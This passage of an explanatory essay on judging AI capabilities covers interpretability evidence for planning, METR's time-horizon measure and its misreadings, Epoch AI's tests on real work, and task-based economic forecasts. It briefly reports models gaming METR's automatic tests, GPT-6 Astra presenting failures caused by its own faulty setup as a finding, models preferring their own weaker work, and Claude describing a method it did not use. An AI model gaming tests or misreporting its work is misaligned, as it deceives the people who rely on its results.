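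Transformer concludes that Bender's view is more a philosophical definition than an empirical description, since no improvement in the models could count against it. This is fair to her claim about meaning, but not to everything in the 2021 paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also wrote that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Those claims are about what is inside the system, which researchers can investigate.

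Even on the argument's own terms, it is also no longer obvious that newer systems have only form to learn from. Bender and Koller accepted that code with tests offers a weak connection to what the code does, and that a suitably equipped learner might pick up some meaning from it. Developers now train models by running the code the models write, and many models learn from images too.

### What researchers have found inside

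In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation implied. Such descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked their main cases by other methods. The results are some evidence that a language model forms a partial model of its reader, though guessing someone's occupation is much less than knowing what they believe or want.

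Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found a group for Texas that formed an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although the model also used a memorised shortcut.

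Their most famous example concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected after a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

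These examples are selected successes. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the study, because the model is private. Several groups have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and their results conflict.

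In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign that it had chosen "habit" before the end of the line. But the model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In a program that sorted a list by its second column, it represented the column number several tokens before it needed it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

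Maar and colleagues conclude more confidently that planning is universal in models with a billion parameters or more. They altered the internal activity of 23 models at the end of a poem's first line, pushing it from one rhyme towards another. The second line usually took the new rhyme, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less planning. They count something as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to select "accountant" before it can correctly write "an". The 14-billion-parameter version of the Qwen-3 model usually got such cases right, but the two smallest versions always wrote "a". In rhyming couplets, even the larger versions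 seldom planned far ahead.

Part of the conflict is about what counts as evidence. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. A model can therefore contain information that doesn't affect its output, and a researcher who only reads out such information will find too many plans. Training on the next word does not rule out planning further ahead. But the claim that language models plan what they say is too general, because the same model may plan one line and improvise another.

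*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) describes a broader kind of hidden processing. It identifies a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that carry ideas the model is using but has not written down. When asked, the model can report these ideas or keep a particular one active. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns, called the "J-space", emerged during training without anyone designing them.

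Public accounts simplified the finding in two ways. Bergmann's *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026) notes that both supporters and critics often took it as a claim that Claude is conscious. The researchers compared the J-space's function with conscious access in people but took no position on whether the model experiences anything. A newspaper column, Seth's *What happens inside AI before it answers?* (2026), presented the discovery as overturning the belief that AI simply "predicted the next word" without organised thinking. But a model's output is still a prediction of the next word, and organised internal processing is one way to arrive at a good one.

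Models may be doing more of their reasoning internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

Mathematics is a hard test for the claim that models only rearrange text. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had left open, including ten solved by OpenAI's systems, and computers have checked some of the year's AI proofs. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but a persuasive style can't help a proof pass the check. The parrot argument attributes the apparent sense of machine text to a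 generous reader, which doesn't explain why a proof passes.

Like every human proof, these proofs put familiar symbols in a new order, so in one sense they are rearranged text. Rearranging in that sense places no limit on what a model can do. If "rearranging" instead means staying close to passages in the training data, it doesn't explain how a model could solve a problem whose solution nobody had written down. Nearly all plausible-looking arrangements of mathematical phrases are wrong, and a checker would reject them. A system may make many attempts and discard the failures, which matters when judging how far to trust a single attempt. But a correct proof has to be among the attempts, and shuffling phrases would not produce one in any practical amount of time.

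The proofs don't settle the dispute about meaning. Bender could accept all of these theorems and still deny that the model understood them, since the checker itself works without understanding the symbols.

### The opposite shortcut

Some replies to the parrot argument make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk rightly says that if a chatbot does in moments what took skilled people weeks, the world will change regardless of how the chatbot does it. But he writes that in most fields AI systems "rival all but the most gifted humans", and supports this with a list of tasks they do well, which doesn't show how often they fail or what else they can do.

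Mounk adds that people may think by matching patterns too, so the parrot description might mean that chatbots are more like us. He compares their chess with the intuition of the champion Garry Kasparov. This again infers too much from mechanism, because two systems can both match patterns and still make completely different mistakes.

The Yale Review describes a test that shows the difference. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size is irrelevant, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added details like this. Those models are old, so the result doesn't show that current ones fail. But it shows that a system can write out correct-looking arithmetic and score well on the usual problems without using the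 method a reader would assume.

A model's account of its own method is no better as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

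Fluency and reasoning may even be separable within one model. *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) summarises another result from the J-space research. When the researchers disabled the workspace, the model lost its flexible reasoning but kept writing fluent text. Equivalent damage would probably make a person sound confused, but a user would get little warning from the model's prose, at least on an easy subject.

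### Which inferences hold

Some conclusions about what a model can do follow from how it works. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Maar and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that such a system cannot do principled reasoning on its own. The fixed computation does limit one-token answers, since some problems need more steps than one pass through the network allows. But the same limit does not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because it gets another pass with every token, or to an agent that can hand the calculation to a program.

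The training data also helps predict where a model will fail. A model cannot know about events after its data ends unless someone tells it or it can search. Pretraining also rewards probable text, whether or not it is true, so we should expect a model to make up plausible claims about subjects its data barely covers. We should also expect a weak model to give the usual answer when the right one is unusual, as the smallest Qwen models did when they wrote "a" before "accountant".

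All of these are reasons to test a model for a particular weakness, and a test can show that a later model has overcome it. "It predicts the next word, so it will never do this" is a much stronger claim, because it is true only if no system with this kind of output could do the task. A single genuine success would refute it, though one success is not evidence that the model is reliable.

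## What does METR's time-horizon graph measure, and how is it misread?

Describing what a model can do in general requires testing it on many tasks and combining the results into a number people can understand. METR uses the time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. METR plots it against each model's release date, and the points rise exponentially. The graph is one of the most widely shared in the AI debate, and people often misread it.

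METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extrapolated from this trend that in under five years agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

### How METR builds the graph

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a test of success that a computer can run. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

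METR takes the geometric mean of the human times from successful attempts only. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took during quality checks.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model gamed the automatic test instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

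p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve is fitted against the logarithm of task length, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^b, whether it goes from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

GPT-5 makes a good worked example. METR's report from August 2025, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed it, gave the model a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so:

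(137/25)^b = 4, which gives b ≈ 0.81

A model with a "two-hour horizon" was expected to have a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task, from odds of (137/60)^0.81, or about 1.95 to 1. Its chance of completing an eight-hour task was about 26%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. If the same ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon is a little over 3 hours, and the formula gives a success rate of about 92% on one-hour tasks. It would be badly wrong to conclude from the "50%" that this model fails half of all tasks.

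These percentages are less reliable than they look because METR fits the whole curve with only two parameters, so results on long tasks also affect the curve for short ones. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model does short tasks as well as before.

The curve also averages over tasks a model always fails and tasks it fails only sometimes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with the two agents in Rabanser and colleagues' measure of reliability, an employer would much rather know which tasks are in each group than just the average.

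### What the number does not mean

Many of the corrections to misreadings of the graph have come from METR's own staff. In an interview that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes, Sydney Von Arx of METR said that people were "reading too much into the graph". In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote a list of misinterpretations, which METR published.

The time horizon measures how much human labour a task would take, not how long an AI can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can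 understand.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. A programmer who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of that programmer's work.

Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work in 2025, it found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes on those tasks. METR's researcher put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.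 These figures describe old models, and the gaps may have narrowed since.

A model with a horizon of X hours is not necessarily ready to take over tasks shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. GPT-5's curve reaches 98% at tasks of about one minute, but the fit is least reliable at that end of the curve. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no mistakes in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

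Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. METR's trial with software developers is better evidence on that question because it measured working time directly.

### How precise is it?

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To get such intervals, METR randomly resamples its tasks and results thousands of times and recalculates the horizon each time. A METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

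The intervals grew because, as models improved, METR was running out of tasks they failed. It needs plenty of those to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human completion times. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

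GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the same revision, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models had not changed at all. Most of the difference came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs, and it made recent progress look faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
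| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row uses the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again. Depending on the period covered, the doubling time implies growth of about four or seventeen times a year, so someone who quotes it without the period can pick either figure.

METR's researcher thinks the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon, and an outside check supports him. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them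 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and all the points on the graph move up together, so the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. That could happen, since METR has mostly had to estimate the times for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR's most skilled people had attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

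A more basic doubt is whether the time a task takes a person measures how hard it is for a machine. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. METR's researcher says he doesn't know why.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

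In METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Part of the rapid growth between them may therefore reflect a range of the scale where gains are easier to make. This can't explain the growth since then, which has occurred in a range where the scale is more reliable.

### Which caveats each side leaves out

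People who are excited or frightened by the graph tend to leave out what kind of tasks it covers and what counts as success. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. But doubling a model's time horizon does not make it twice as good in any ordinary sense. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled and the curve relating its success rate to task length had kept the same shape, its chance of completing a one-hour software task would have risen from 66% to 78%.

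The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the January revision to argue that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, and that this suggested AGI in about three years. Its author expected the growth to slow and acknowledged that all the tasks involved coding. But AGI would have to handle every other kind of task too, and METR had warned that the faster trend came partly from a change in the mix of tasks.

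Small modeling choices can greatly change forecasts of this kind. METR's researcher notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, one assumption about how quickly the growth speeds up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is hardly any data for choosing between those dates.

Sceptics more often leave out the trend. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argued in 2025 that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he later accepted for the sake of argument that METR had drawn its graph carefully, but put quotation marks around "succeed" when describing a horizon that had reached sixteen hours. He has a point, because a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. The sixteen-hour figure is also suspect because METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons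 longer than that.

METR's reply to the first complaint is that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubles every seven months, it reaches the same length about 16 months later, so requiring 80% reliability would delay the trend but not eliminate it. The reply is weaker for work that needs near-perfect reliability, where METR expects a similar trend but has not measured one.

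The true figure may lie above the estimate as well as below it, so wide error bars don't show that the graph exaggerates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally but thought her forecast was already much too conservative.

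The most serious challenge uses data from actual work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's graph with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 for Google.

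Naam's title overstates what this comparison shows. He criticises long horizons that people outside METR produced by converting scores on a different index. The tasks also differ. METR's are tidy and its human times come from newcomers, while a company's employees hand over untidy jobs that depend on what they already know, so METR's graph can be right about its own tasks and still be a poor guide to the company's. METR had warned about this from the start, having found in 2025 that models did worse on "messier" tasks.

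But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations would predict. This is harder for METR to answer. If only the level were lower, real work would follow the same curve after a delay, as with the 80% horizon, but if the slope is lower too, the delay will keep getting longer. Four months at one company is too little to settle whether the slope is lower, and employees may give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

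### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the graph, accompanied by the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

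According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's researcher had defended an extrapolation of the original trend that reached one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the rate Faisal gives, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 167 hours in about seven months.

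It isn't clear what a one-month horizon would mean. Most month-long jobs involve other people, and METR's earlier suite had no tasks that required a model to work with a person over several exchanges. In the new suite, most of the figures for how long tasks take humans are also estimates.

Two news reports of the update misstate the doubling time on the original plot. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give it as four months, but it was seven. Four months is close to METR's later figure for models released since 2023.

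The models did worse where the work required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the designs, and none was good enough for METR to use. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for this progress, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, of the "normal technology" camp, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

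Reinforcement learning is again the likely explanation, since a computer could check the answers to all of METR's older tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-check work might not have sped up in the same way. METR's researcher points out that developers can also train models on whatever a computer can grade, so computer-graded tests tend to overstate the models' abilities unless they are more realistic than the exercises the laboratories already use.

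### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with real work more directly, by giving models jobs its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People mark the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. Models may earn most of their marks on the easy criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer.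 It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

An imperfect result can still save time, though someone has to find and fix the mistakes. On some tasks, AI results are good enough. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested the next versions. The two models roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

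The test covers a few tasks at one research organisation, so the gap might be smaller, or reversed, in a hospital or a law firm. But an employer who relied on the index would have thought the two models were interchangeable. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not count on a model to notice flaws in its own work.

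## How do economic forecasts represent what AI can do?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth or jobs usually start from a list of the tasks people do at work. They rely on someone's judgement of which tasks AI could speed up, then add assumptions about how many of those tasks firms will hand over to AI and how much money that will save. They use this method because there is no agreed way to convert benchmark scores into dollars, and nobody can check a benchmark index against the work of a whole economy, as Epoch AI could with the work of its own staff.

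Economic forecasts represent what AI can do as a percentage in their first step. This percentage mostly leaves out the differences between a chatbot and an agent, or between a model that is usually right and one that is reliably right. It also becomes outdated. A forecast that people quote in 2026 may depend on opinions about ChatGPT as it was in early 2023.

### What "exposed" means

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) made the best-known set of judgements in *GPTs are GPTs*. The second "GPTs" stands for "general-purpose technologies", economists' name for inventions like the steam engine that spread through the whole economy. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of the work done in 1,016 American occupations, and asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each task with no loss of quality.

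A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone would do this. It is indirectly exposed if ChatGPT alone would not, but someone could build software around the model that would. The researchers and a group of annotators who had reviewed model output for OpenAI made one set of ratings, and GPT-4 made another.

In the headline figures, a directly exposed task counts as one and an indirectly exposed task as a half. If a job has ten equally important tasks, with two directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, its score is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 40%. On this measure, about 80% of American workers have jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have jobs with more than half exposed.

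The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a worker who spends a tenth of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks saves only two hours if AI halves the time they take. The second figure depends heavily on software that did not exist when the raters assessed the tasks. With ChatGPT alone, the human raters put only 3% of workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. Counting every indirectly exposed task in full raises that to 49%. The weight of one half represents the extra investment that the software would need, but it is a convention rather than a measured value.

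The human raters were familiar with language models but knew little about most of the jobs, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. These raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure. Both withheld the label from about 85% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time even if they had applied it at random at those rates. Agreement was considerably better when indirect exposure was also counted.

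Eloundou and colleagues said that their ratings do not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and do not predict adoption. Later publications have described the ratings more loosely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) calls a job exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes the same ratings as estimates of how susceptible tasks are to automation.

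The "automate" reading has some basis. When the original researchers checked their own labels, they found that halving the time usually meant the AI could do the core of the task, or nearly all of it. But whether an employer then needs fewer people also depends on demand. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may want more of it. The economist Ilian Mihov gives the example of radiologists in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AI can read scans, and hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can get through many more images.

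A reader told that 19% of workers have jobs AI "could automate" will probably conclude, wrongly, that 19% of jobs will be lost.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The most quoted low forecast uses these ratings as its first input. In it, Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

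Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy as a whole becomes about 0.1% more productive. To get a forecast, he needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving there:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

The 19.9% is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, which Acemoglu derived from Eloundou and colleagues' data. It is a different quantity from their 19% of workers. The human raters were thinking of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and of software that someone might build on it.

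The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within the decade. For the rest, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, the costs of implementation may exceed the benefits. The figure comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image), not language models. A firm may have to pay for a vision system to be built and trained to inspect its products, but it can rent a language model that thousands of others also use. The 23% may therefore well be too low for chatbots and agents.

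The 27% is the saving in labour costs on a task that AI takes on. Acemoglu got it by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, by Noy and Zhang, professionals did short writing tasks about 40% faster with the ChatGPT of early 2023. In the other, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer-support staff became 14% more productive with an assistant built on GPT-3. The last number, 0.535, is labour's share of the costs in exposed work, and it is included because saving on wages doesn't reduce the cost of buildings and machines.

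So the three inputs that describe AI come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5, guesses about future software, and image recognition. Acemoglu released the paper in 2024 and used the evidence available at the time. He argued that 0.66% could be too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for a machine to learn, and he put the figure below 0.53% after allowing for harder ones. But anyone who cites 0.66% today as an estimate of what current AI will do is relying on an extrapolation from systems several generations old.

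As an illustration, and not as a forecast, suppose that firms could profitably automate 80% of the exposed tasks and save 50% on each:

19.9% × 80% × 50% × 0.535 ≈ 4.3%

Raising both the profitable share and the saving makes the estimate more than six times larger. Raising the profitable share alone takes it from 0.66% to 2.3%, while raising the saving alone takes it only to 1.2%. The profitable share, which comes from the vision study, therefore lowers the estimate more than any other input, and it is also the input least connected to the AI people are arguing about.

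Economists who publish forecasts differ by similar amounts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs used by Acemoglu, by Aghion and Bunel, and by Korinek and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu, and Korinek and colleagues' 2026 model for Anthropic uses a closely related one.

| Forecast | Share of economy exposed | Share profitable or adopted | Saving per task | Labour share | Total gain | Gain per year (points) |
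|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Illustration above | 19.9% | 80% | 50% | 53.5% | 4.3% in 10 years | 0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek et al., modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek et al., substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
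| Korinek et al., extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues state savings as logarithms, so 0.80 means that costs fall by about 55%. None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than about three times Acemoglu's, but their estimate is ten times his because the inputs are multiplied together. A result given to two decimal places can therefore look precise even when a defensible change to each uncertain input would move it by a factor of ten.

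### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Acemoglu could be right that the gains will be small for some time even if his inputs are wrong. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, whereas Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15%. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, and call that massive. An economy doubles in 15 years at 4.7% annual growth and grows tenfold at 16.6%.

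They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. If machines can replace workers everywhere, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. But they list five conditions that would all have to hold in reality. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. There would have to be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in making it. Damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay small relative to the gain. AI would also have to automate research.

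The condition about spending is the least obvious. When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller part of their income on it and more on things that still need scarce people, land or materials. Further improvements in the cheap thing then add little to GDP. Something similar happens inside a single project. Suppose desk work takes 80% of the time needed to develop a drug and patient trials take the other 20%. An AI that did all the desk work instantly would make development five times faster, and a better AI would not speed it up further.

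There is also good evidence that adoption is shallow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff economists report that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 that firms fall into three groups. Most have not really started. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their measured productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Economists call this dip before a rise a J-curve, and it is common when a new technology requires new skills and procedures before it raises productivity.

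This argument is persuasive about the next few years, but it doesn't support a figure like 0.66%, because knowing that the gains will be delayed doesn't help much in estimating how large they will be.

Acemoglu's own argument now depends more on what AI can do. He told Fortune (2026) that really large gains from automation would need something close to AGI, and that current models perform badly on too many aspects of real work. A sufficiently good model could prove him wrong about that, but it would not by itself refute Moll and Imas, who already assume such a model is coming.

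### If AI automates research

The main objection to all of these task-based estimates is that they treat AI as a cheaper way of doing existing work and leave out its effect on new ideas. A better battery design raises output everywhere people use batteries, and AI that improved AI would add more researchers, who could improve it further. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate. It also cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Aghion and Bunel partly agree with the objection, since they expect the gains they estimate to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

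Carollo and colleagues think that AI is already speeding up research in general, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The theorem adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it to build something, but it is now much harder to justify leaving research out of a ten-year forecast on the ground that AI can't do any.

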